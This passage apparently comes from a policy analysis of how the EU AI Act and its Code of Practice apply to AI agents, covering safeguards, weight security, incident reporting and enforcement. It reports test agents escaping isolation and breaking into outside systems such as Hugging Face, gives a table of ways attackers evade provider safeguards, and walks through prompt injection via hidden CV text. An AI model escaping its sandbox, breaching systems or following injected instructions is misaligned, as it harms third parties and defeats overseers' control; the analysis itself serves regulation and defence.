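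A provider can learn more by looking at everything an account does. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts that do security work belongs to an attacker, and each request from such an account is 1.05 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest tester. If the requests are independent, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker after *n* requests are:

(1 / 9,999) × 1.05<sup>*n*</sup>

After 20 requests, the probability is about 1 in 3,800, which is too low to justify closing the account. After 200 requests, it is about 63%, which is high enough to justify an investigation even though no single request was suspicious. This fits Anthropic's explanation that it detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

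The attacker can spread the 200 requests over ten accounts, which keeps the odds that any one account is malicious at 1 in 3,800 unless the provider links the accounts. Monitoring also fails if attackers and honest testers behave identically, because each request then multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 1.05 and adds no information.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 can cover the model inside a coding agent even if the agent is not high-risk. Point (a) of Article 55(1) requires the model provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm, and the provider has to document the results. Under point (b), the provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the development, sale or use of the model.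 Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. (Point (c) concerns the reporting of serious incidents.)

The word "use" in point (b) matters for agents because it extends the provider's duty to models that other companies have built into products. However, the duty covers only systemic risks, which Article 3(65) defines as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The risk of one fraudster using an agent to e-mail pensioners in the name of their bank would probably not meet this definition, but the risk of a model letting thousands of fraudsters do so might.

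The Code of Practice interprets point (d) as a duty to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release of the model. Despite its wording, the point therefore has little to do with hijacking. For example, it would not require a laboratory to make its model ignore instructions hidden in a CV.

### Four mandatory risks

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these briefly stated duties into a procedure and sets out ten commitments for companies that sign. A signatory must complete the full assessment before it places a model on the market, and repeat it after certain later changes.

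The assessment starts with a list of risks. Every signatory has to examine four of them:

- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by making them possible for people with less skill.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include helping someone to develop or obtain such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers.
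- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

The espionage campaign would come under cyber offence. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to privacy, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, and develop scenarios for each risk it identifies.

The Code covers agents mainly in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. These include "capabilities to operate autonomously", long-term planning and tool use, as well as circumstances outside the model, such as the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The European Commission cites several of these entries as examples of how the Code addresses agents. The entries require signatories to consider agents but do not set any particular limit on them.

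### Testing the model as an agent

A laboratory that tests a model only as a chatbot could greatly underestimate how dangerous it is. A model that describes a cyberattack badly may still be able to carry one out if it can run commands, read the error messages and try again.

Appendix 3.2 therefore requires tests to match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access", where scaffolding is the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. Testers must take account of planned products, and of products that use similar models if the signatory knows about them. They must also draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could. After the espionage campaign, it would be hard to justify testing cyber offence without software that divides a task among several agents.

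The testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because an attacker may find a way past them later. They also have to test how well the safeguards work against someone trying to defeat them. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The Code makes an exception for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one the signatory has already assessed. It makes another if the signatory searches early but finds no qualified evaluators, though the signatory must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty.

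Gardhouse and colleagues object that mandatory outside evaluations happen only at set intervals and can overlook misuse that unfolds slowly. The Code partly addresses this by requiring lighter tests throughout the model's life and monitoring after its release. But tests can only cover misuse that their designers thought of, however often they are run.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

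The signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for each of the four mandatory risks. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, a tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The signatory would also have to decide in advance which safeguards a model at this tier needs.

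The assessment has to include a safety margin. If the model succeeds in almost every part of a simulated break-in, the laboratory shouldn't assume the model is safely below the tier, because better scaffolding might help it finish. The margin must also allow for the chance that attackers remove or get around safeguards.

If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not proceed. It can withhold the model, restrict access or add safeguards, and must then reassess the risk. For a model already on sale, this can mean withdrawing it.

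The main weakness of this procedure is that each signatory sets its own tiers and decides which level of risk is acceptable. It must justify these choices to the AI Office, but the Code sets no common limit. Two laboratories could therefore follow their own frameworks correctly and still reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

Each company also has a conflict of interest, because the people who want to sell a model may influence the decision about its safety. Commitment 8 addresses this by dividing responsibility for managing risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

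### Safeguards against misuse

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes prompts designed to bypass the model's rules and attempts to retrain it. Its eight examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and gradual access for vetted users.

Only one of the examples, "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", is specifically about agents. It includes identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. If a hospital noticed an agent probing its network, identification could help it find out which AI laboratory to call. But an attacker has good reason to remove the identification, so it will probably work better for tracing accidents than for stopping spies.

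According to SecurityWeek, Google is using a form of staged release for its new frontier model, giving it first to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. The defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before others get access to it. They lose this advantage if they do not make the repairs in time.

Verified access addresses a problem that filters cannot solve, because checking the user can supply information missing from the request. The attackers in the espionage campaign only had to tell Claude that they worked for security companies. If Anthropic had required proof before unlocking advanced cyber functions, the lie would have been harder to maintain. A well-funded group could still set up a front company or steal a customer's login. Honest researchers without an employer might also find it hard to qualify.

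After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which may help others recognise an attacker who moves to a different model.

| Safeguard | What the provider examines | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
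| Refusal training | The current request and conversation | Divide the task or invent a legitimate purpose |
| Input and output classifiers | Individual texts, or a longer series | Make each text look like ordinary technical work |
| Staged release | Who gets the model early | Wait for the wider release |
| Verified access | The user's identity and work | Use a front company or a stolen login |
| Account monitoring and bans | Behaviour over days or weeks | Spread the work over many accounts or providers |

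These safeguards work best together. Splitting an attack across ten accounts is easy if an account requires only an e-mail address, but much harder if each one requires proof of employment at a different security company.

### Protecting the model's weights

A laboratory can apply most of these safeguards only while it controls the computers that run the model. The model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that the laboratory sets during training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, without the laboratory's classifiers or bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

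Under Commitment 6, a signatory has to name the attackers that its security must withstand. These include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines such external threats as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who have major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks but no initial access to the laboratory.

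This definition may soon be outdated. Anthropic concludes from the espionage campaign that attackers can use agents to do the work of teams of experienced hackers. If so, three people with a good agent could soon match the ten professionals, and a team of ten with one could do far more than the definition assumes. The signatory must consider the capabilities of its own models and include other attackers it expects, but the Code does not explicitly name foreign states among them.

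Appendix 4 lists mostly conventional security measures. The laboratory keeps a register of every copy of the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only in temporary memory for legitimate use. At least every six months, it checks who and what has access. It also screens employees with access to unreleased weights and has its defences tested. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

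One of the measures is for the laboratory to limit its outgoing connection speed, which slows theft because the weights are so large. If they occupy one terabyte, an attacker who could send out a megabyte per second would need less than 12 days to steal them. With a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, the theft would take more than three years, giving the security team far more time to notice it.

The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats. Laboratories must use isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that an attacker could also hijack an agent that a laboratory uses internally and gain a trusted employee's access. This is one of the few cases where preventing prompt injection also helps prevent model theft.

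Protecting a model's weights does not prevent copying by distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. SecurityWeek reports that the company Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process that could make distillation cheaper.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The commitment also ends for a model when the signatory publishes its weights or securely deletes them. The reasoning for the first exemption is that a thief gains little from stealing a model if a better one can be downloaded. But this exemption does not protect against misuse of the downloadable model, and each release of a more capable downloadable model can exempt more models.

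### What published figures measure

At a minimum, a misuse evaluation has to measure what the model can do without safeguards and how much of that an attacker can still get it to do with safeguards on.

SecurityWeek reports that Google's new model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity benchmark. The score is evidence of skill, which is useful to defenders and attackers alike. It does not measure how often the model would carry out attacks that a criminal requested, or whether Google would notice them.

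Suppose testers give an agent 50 simulated attacks. Without safeguards, it completes 40. With safeguards, it refuses 45 when the testers state their purpose openly, a 90% refusal rate the laboratory could advertise. When the testers divide the same attacks into small steps, the agent completes 24, and account monitoring stops 14 of these before they do damage. The remaining 10 are the best measure of the danger, but a reader who saw only the refusal rate would expect no more than five.

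The Code requires signatories to report a comparison of this kind to the AI Office, between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

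Outside researchers can fill part of this gap after a model's release, and their work should eventually produce figures that companies did not choose themselves. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days.

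Reports of real misuse are another source of evidence, but it is hard to calculate a rate of misuse from them. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for such groups under the company's September 2026 misuse report and one under the report on the espionage campaign. The difference does not measure growth in misuse, because the newer report covers many cases instead of one. Some of the groups may also have used a chatbot rather than an agent. The reports also omit any groups that Anthropic failed to notice, which nobody outside the company can count.

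### The model inside someone else's agent

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that staged release and access controls can keep the most capable models away from some attackers. But they argue that once a customer has access, these restrictions give the laboratory no control over the agents the customer builds with the model. Preventing misuse then depends heavily on later monitoring and on other companies.

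A laboratory has more control than this suggests when the model runs on its own servers. Each time another company's agent needs a decision about its next step, its software has to send the model the task and the latest tool results. The laboratory can inspect this material, refuse the next step or close the account. The attackers in the espionage campaign had built their own software around Claude, but Anthropic could still cut off their access.

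The laboratory may still be unable to tell which of the software firm's customers is misusing its model. Suppose the firm sells a coding agent to thousands of customers, and one of them uses it to attack a hospital. The laboratory may see only the firm's account, in which the attack is mixed with everyone else's work. If it closes the account, all the other customers lose their agent too. The firm could solve this by sending the laboratory a separate identifier for each customer, but Article 9 does not require the firm to plan for misuse, because its agent is not high-risk.

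The Code's wording supports Gardhouse and colleagues more than the technology does. Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to monitor its model as part of an AI system if the signatory provides or deploys that system itself. For other companies' agents, it lists possible methods, such as collecting reports of misuse and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory also has to document how others build its model into their systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information", so a laboratory that asks its customers few questions will have little to document.

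Gardhouse and colleagues also describe an agent for financial or health advice that gradually steers a user's decisions, while each answer on its own seems helpful. In their example a hijacker does this, but a dishonest agent provider could too. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation mentions interactions over many turns, so a signatory has to consider this risk if it could affect large populations or important decision-makers. None of the examples in Measure 5.1 is designed to detect such gradual steering. The laboratory would have to compare the agent's advice over weeks, and might not know which advice the user should have received.

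The argument is correct for downloadable models. A laboratory that publishes the weights can't inspect later requests, close accounts or withdraw the copies, so it has to judge the risk by what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Measure 5.1 allows for this by requiring safeguards that suit the way the signatory releases the model.

### Signatories and other providers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's Safety and Security chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing, and expects it to improve safety if enough companies adopt it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the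 list.

The chapter has less reach than the number 28 suggests, because only providers of models with systemic risk need it and many of the signatories are small companies. It matters more that most of the leading American laboratories have signed. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety and security work matches the Code.

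Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not settle whether they comply with the law. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code also gives that presumption.

Article 55 still binds a company that has not signed the Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission then has to judge whether these are adequate. For example, the company could use different risk tiers or its own testing procedure, but it could not skip adversarial testing.

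Providers of open models with systemic risk must also assess misuse, even though they have fewer ways to stop it after release. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Act's documentation exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk.

The Commission can also demand information from companies that have not signed the Code. Its first formal requests, on 29 August 2026, covered the security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It may need to do this more often for non-signatories, because they have not promised the detailed reports that signatories must submit.

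## Incident reporting and enforcement

Regulators often depend on companies to tell them when someone has hijacked or misused an agent. Several EU laws require such reports, but they cover different events and set different deadlines. The AI Office's first major case under the AI Act concerns agents that broke into other organisations' systems without having been hijacked.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

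Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. It doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. Other duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, manufacturers of products with digital elements and organisations that control personal data.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Start date |
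|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, for signatories | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 for the first signatories |
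| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | In practice 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours | National computer security incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |
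| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority | May 2018 |

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that causes none of these does not meet the definition. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, so its signatories have to report some events that the Act's definition may not cover.

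The start date of Article 73 is less clear than it appears in the table. According to Legal 500, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. However, Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, so until it applies, there are in practice no high-risk systems to report on.

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act started 15 months before most of that law's other requirements. It also covers products that were already on the market.

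### Reports after a hijacking or misuse

Suppose that in January 2027 a doctored CV makes a supermarket's web-based recruitment agent send every applicant's file to a stranger. Article 73 of the AI Act would not apply yet, and the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover an agent that customers use only through a website. The supermarket would still have to notify the data protection authority. If the software firm that supplies the agent hosts the files, it would have to tell the supermarket about the breach.

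Once Article 73 applies to the agent, the same theft could also be a serious incident, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. It is unclear how many files an attacker would have to steal for the theft to qualify. In 2025, a document published by the Council of the EU listed guidance on reporting serious incidents as still in preparation.

A coding agent installed on developers' computers is already subject to stricter reporting rules under the Cyber Resilience Act. If a stranger's forum post leads the agent to install a malicious package, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send a warning. The Act counts an incident as severe if malicious code runs in the product or in a user's systems, so the manufacturer doesn't need to decide first whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. A demonstration by honest researchers, like PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity, would not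 normally trigger the reporting duty, because a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it.

Deliberate misuse triggers fewer reports. If a customer tells a coding agent to break into a hospital, the agent's security is intact, so its manufacturer probably has nothing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 73 does not apply either, because the agent is not high-risk. Under the Code, the laboratory that developed the model has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts the hospital's operations. The hospital may have to report the attack under NIS2, but it may not know that the attacker used an agent.

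All the fixed deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of the problem, so none starts if nobody notices the stolen files. A company that keeps poor logs may therefore have less to report than one that monitors its agents closely. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

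### Which authority is responsible

The AI Office supervises models and, under the Omnibus's same-company rule, agents whose provider or corporate group also makes the underlying model. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other agents. Mondaq adds that the AI Office also oversees AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which the EU designates under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The result depends on who owns what:

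- For a laboratory's own coding agent, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent.
- For the software firm's recruitment agent, the AI Office supervises the laboratory's model and a national authority supervises the agent.
- For a shopping assistant built into a designated online marketplace, the AI Office supervises the assistant even if the marketplace rents the model from someone else.

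A single supervisor is useful when it is unclear whether an attack succeeded because of the model or the tools around it. In the recruitment case, the national authority might find that the e-mail tool was too permissive, while the AI Office holds the evidence about the model, so the two would have to cooperate.

The same-company rule changes who supervises an AI system but adds no security duties. If a laboratory's coding agent is not high-risk, the AI Office cannot enforce Article 15 against the laboratory for that agent. The Office can still examine the agent's model under Article 55 if the model has systemic risk.

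### The AI Office's powers and the maximum fines

The AI Office now supervises models that can be contained in tools and services such as agents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office usually starts by requesting information. For models, Article 91 allows it to demand any documents and information needed to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

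The office can make two kinds of request about agents under its exclusive competence. A company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. If the request is made by formal decision, the company also risks a fine for an incomplete answer.

If the AI Office evaluates a model, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

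Article 101 limits fines for model providers to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies if a provider withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission requested.

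Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover apply to prohibited practices, not to breaches of Article 55. Some press reports give these higher figures, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Providers of high-risk systems generally face fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and a manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act faces up to €15 million or 2.5%.

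The AI Office may find its powers hard to use. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the office's staff at around 125. A right of access in EU law also does not help much if another government prevents the company from granting access. The article reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

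### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a server that stores software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the solution to their test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved.

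Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx reports that Claude got in through weak passwords and access points that required no login, not through newly discovered flaws.

These incidents are cases of loss of control. The agents carried out the break-ins while working on tests that their own developers had arranged. No outside attacker had hijacked them, and no criminal customer had ordered the break-ins. A filter against injected instructions would not have stopped the agents, because there were no such instructions, but better isolation or limits on outgoing connections might have.

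*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September. During a test, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Virkkunen also mentioned Meta and independent evaluators when she spoke to the AI Act's panel of scientific experts, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

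Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the incidents before going public. But according to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a required report about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. In November, Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

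### Requests for information

In August, the AI Office sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring to providers of the most advanced models, according to Virkkunen. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent requests.

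On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to DN, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. The answers could affect the AI Office's understanding of the risk. They could also affect the legal case, because the Commission bases its authority partly on effects within the EU.

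Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. "Investigation" in these reports can therefore mean either information requests or formal proceedings. As of early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, found a breach or imposed a fine.

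### Whether the Act covers a failed test

Lawyers who think the Act does not cover these incidents rely mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

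Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, also warned that current rules do not apply to the testing phase. But Benifei told Soares that the Commission has the legal powers to act. The two statements are compatible if he meant the Commission's powers over models already on the market.

Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions is weaker support for the Commission than it first appears, because an accidental escape does not fit the Act's definition of such testing well. Article 3(57) defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that enters a company's live systems has reached the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents in isolated environments.

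Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations before a model's first release and appropriate measures throughout its life. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If they began only with the sale, a laboratory could postpone its first risk assessment until release, which would defeat much of the purpose of Article 55.

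An official told Euronews, according to Punto Informatico, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that enforcement can start in the testing phase if a loss of control affects the internal market.

The difference matters because the likely failure happened before the escape. If the Act applies only once an agent escapes, OpenAI had no duty under it to build a secure test environment, though the Commission could still object to what the company did afterwards, such as reporting too late. If the duties cover the model's whole life, poor isolation can itself be a breach. Bloomberg's sources suggest the broader reading when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

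The Commission has asked which models caused the incidents, and the answer may help settle individual cases. Article 2(8) excludes only testing before release. If a laboratory was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the exclusion would be much harder to invoke, even though the test was internal. If the laboratory never intended to sell the model, the Commission would find it harder to treat the laboratory as its provider, because the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market.

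The dates also make enforcement harder, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July and the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August. OpenAI already had duties under Article 55 in July, but it could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before the penalties applied. The Commission would have a stronger case for punishing failures that continued after 2 August, or incomplete answers to its requests.

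Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if the model has not been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggests that regulators specify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problems. Such limits would address the cause of these incidents more directly than a recall, because both companies' agents caused the damage through an internet connection they were not supposed to have.

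## Duties divided among companies, and proposals to close the gap

The agents that escaped their tests at OpenAI and Anthropic ran on those companies' own models, so nobody disputes whose agents they were. Responsibility is harder to assign when a hijacked agent contains parts from several companies. The AI Act requires some of these companies to share information, but the company best placed to stop an attack may have no duty to do so.

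### One hijacking and four companies

Suppose it is January 2028 and the high-risk rules apply to the recruitment agent. An AI laboratory supplies the model, and the software firm built the agent. The agent sends every CV to a third company's online document converter, which turns files into plain text. The supermarket chain has connected the agent to a mailbox that can send messages to any address, as the firm's instructions allow.

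An applicant submits the CV with the hidden white paragraph. The converter extracts that paragraph with the rest of the CV, and the plain text no longer shows that it was white. The other applicants' files are then stolen as before.

| Company | What it knew | What it could have done | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | How often injected instructions succeed in its own tests | Train the model to resist them better | Give the software firm documentation, Article 53(1)(b) |
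| Converter company | That its output includes invisible text | Remove or flag that text | Conclude a written agreement with the software firm, Article 25(4) |
| Software firm | Which tools the agent can call | Restrict the e-mail tool | Manage risks and protect the agent, Articles 9 and 15 |
| Supermarket | Which mailbox it had connected | Connect a restricted mailbox | Follow the instructions, Article 26(1), and secure personal data, Article 32 GDPR |

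The software firm reasonably has the heaviest duty, because a restricted e-mail tool would have prevented the theft whatever the other companies did. But the firm depended on those companies for information. If nobody told it that the converter keeps white text, it may have assumed that the agent reads only the text a recruiter can see.

The converter company is neither a model provider nor the provider of a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider such suppliers perhaps the hardest case, because an agent's tools are central to what it can do and how dangerous it is. If the converter uses AI, the company is the provider of an AI system, but probably not a high-risk one.

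The supermarket remains the deployer even if the agent runs on the software firm's servers. The Commission's final guidelines on transparency describe a deployer as someone who takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), this does not necessarily require technical control.

### What the laboratory must tell the software firm

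Under Article 53(1)(b), the laboratory must give documentation to companies that want to build its model into their systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This duty applies whether or not the finished agent is high-risk, but open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

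Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation, such as permitted uses, input formats and the technical means needed for integration. It does not mention test results for prompt injection. A laboratory could therefore complete every item and still leave out these results, which the software firm needs most.

The general wording of Article 53(1)(b) covers more than the list. A model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions is a limitation, and the firm can hardly comply with Article 15 without knowing about it. The laboratory may protect its trade secrets, but an attack success rate for each setting would reveal few of them. If the laboratory refuses to share this information, the firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2).

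Even a laboratory willing to share information can describe only what it has tested. Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, proposes that providers state when they have not tested how a model behaves among other agents. This would take almost no effort, and the software firm would know which tests it has to run itself.

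### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(2) deals with companies that take over a provider's duties by changing a system. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. If the supermarket did this, it would become the provider of a high-risk system it had not built.

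The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would owe the supermarket the documentation, warnings and test access mentioned earlier. The supermarket could, for instance, ask how the summariser responded to hidden instructions in earlier tests.

Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the original provider does not have to help a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one if the provider "has clearly specified" that nobody should do so. A clear exclusion can also keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class, so one well-drafted restriction can free the provider from both this duty and Article 15.

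A good argument for the opt-out is that a company that never wanted its summariser to rank applicants should not have to bear the burden of a customer's decision to use it that way, and the customer had fair warning. If the supermarket cannot get the documentation it needs for a conformity assessment, it should not use the tool for ranking. But the supermarket may never realise it has become a provider. The applicants would then depend on a company that knows little about the system and does not know it has to protect them.

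The opt-out is also badly worded. When a company uses it, the whole paragraph stops applying, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Under a literal reading, the company might therefore remain the provider of the changed system. A court would probably limit the opt-out to cooperation and documentation, because the rest of its text mentions only those.

### Agreements with suppliers

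In the hijacking example, nobody has changed the agent's purpose, so the relevant rule is Article 25(4). This requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The rule already covered suppliers of tools and services, and the Omnibus added suppliers of AI models. The software firm therefore needs an agreement with the laboratory as well as the converter company.

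A useful agreement would require the converter company to disclose that its output includes invisible text, announce changes in advance, and keep logs for investigations. With that information, the firm could have compared the extracted text with an image of the page.

This rule requires no agreement with suppliers for a coding agent that is not high-risk. It also exempts tools, other than general-purpose models, that are available to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the firm would get no promises from the developers of an open-source converter. The rule also depends on the firm knowing its suppliers in advance, which is difficult if the agent finds new tools while working.

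Enforcement is another weakness. Article 99 requires member states to penalise infringements by "operators", but the definition of that term in Article 3(8) does not include tool suppliers. If the converter company refuses to sign, the firm's main remedy is to buy from someone else, which is easy with a converter but much harder when the supplier is one of the few laboratories that make the best models.

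The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the terms will produce the cooperation that agents need. The terms could still help a small firm, which would otherwise have to negotiate with a laboratory's lawyers without a draft to start from.

### Agents that meet without a contract

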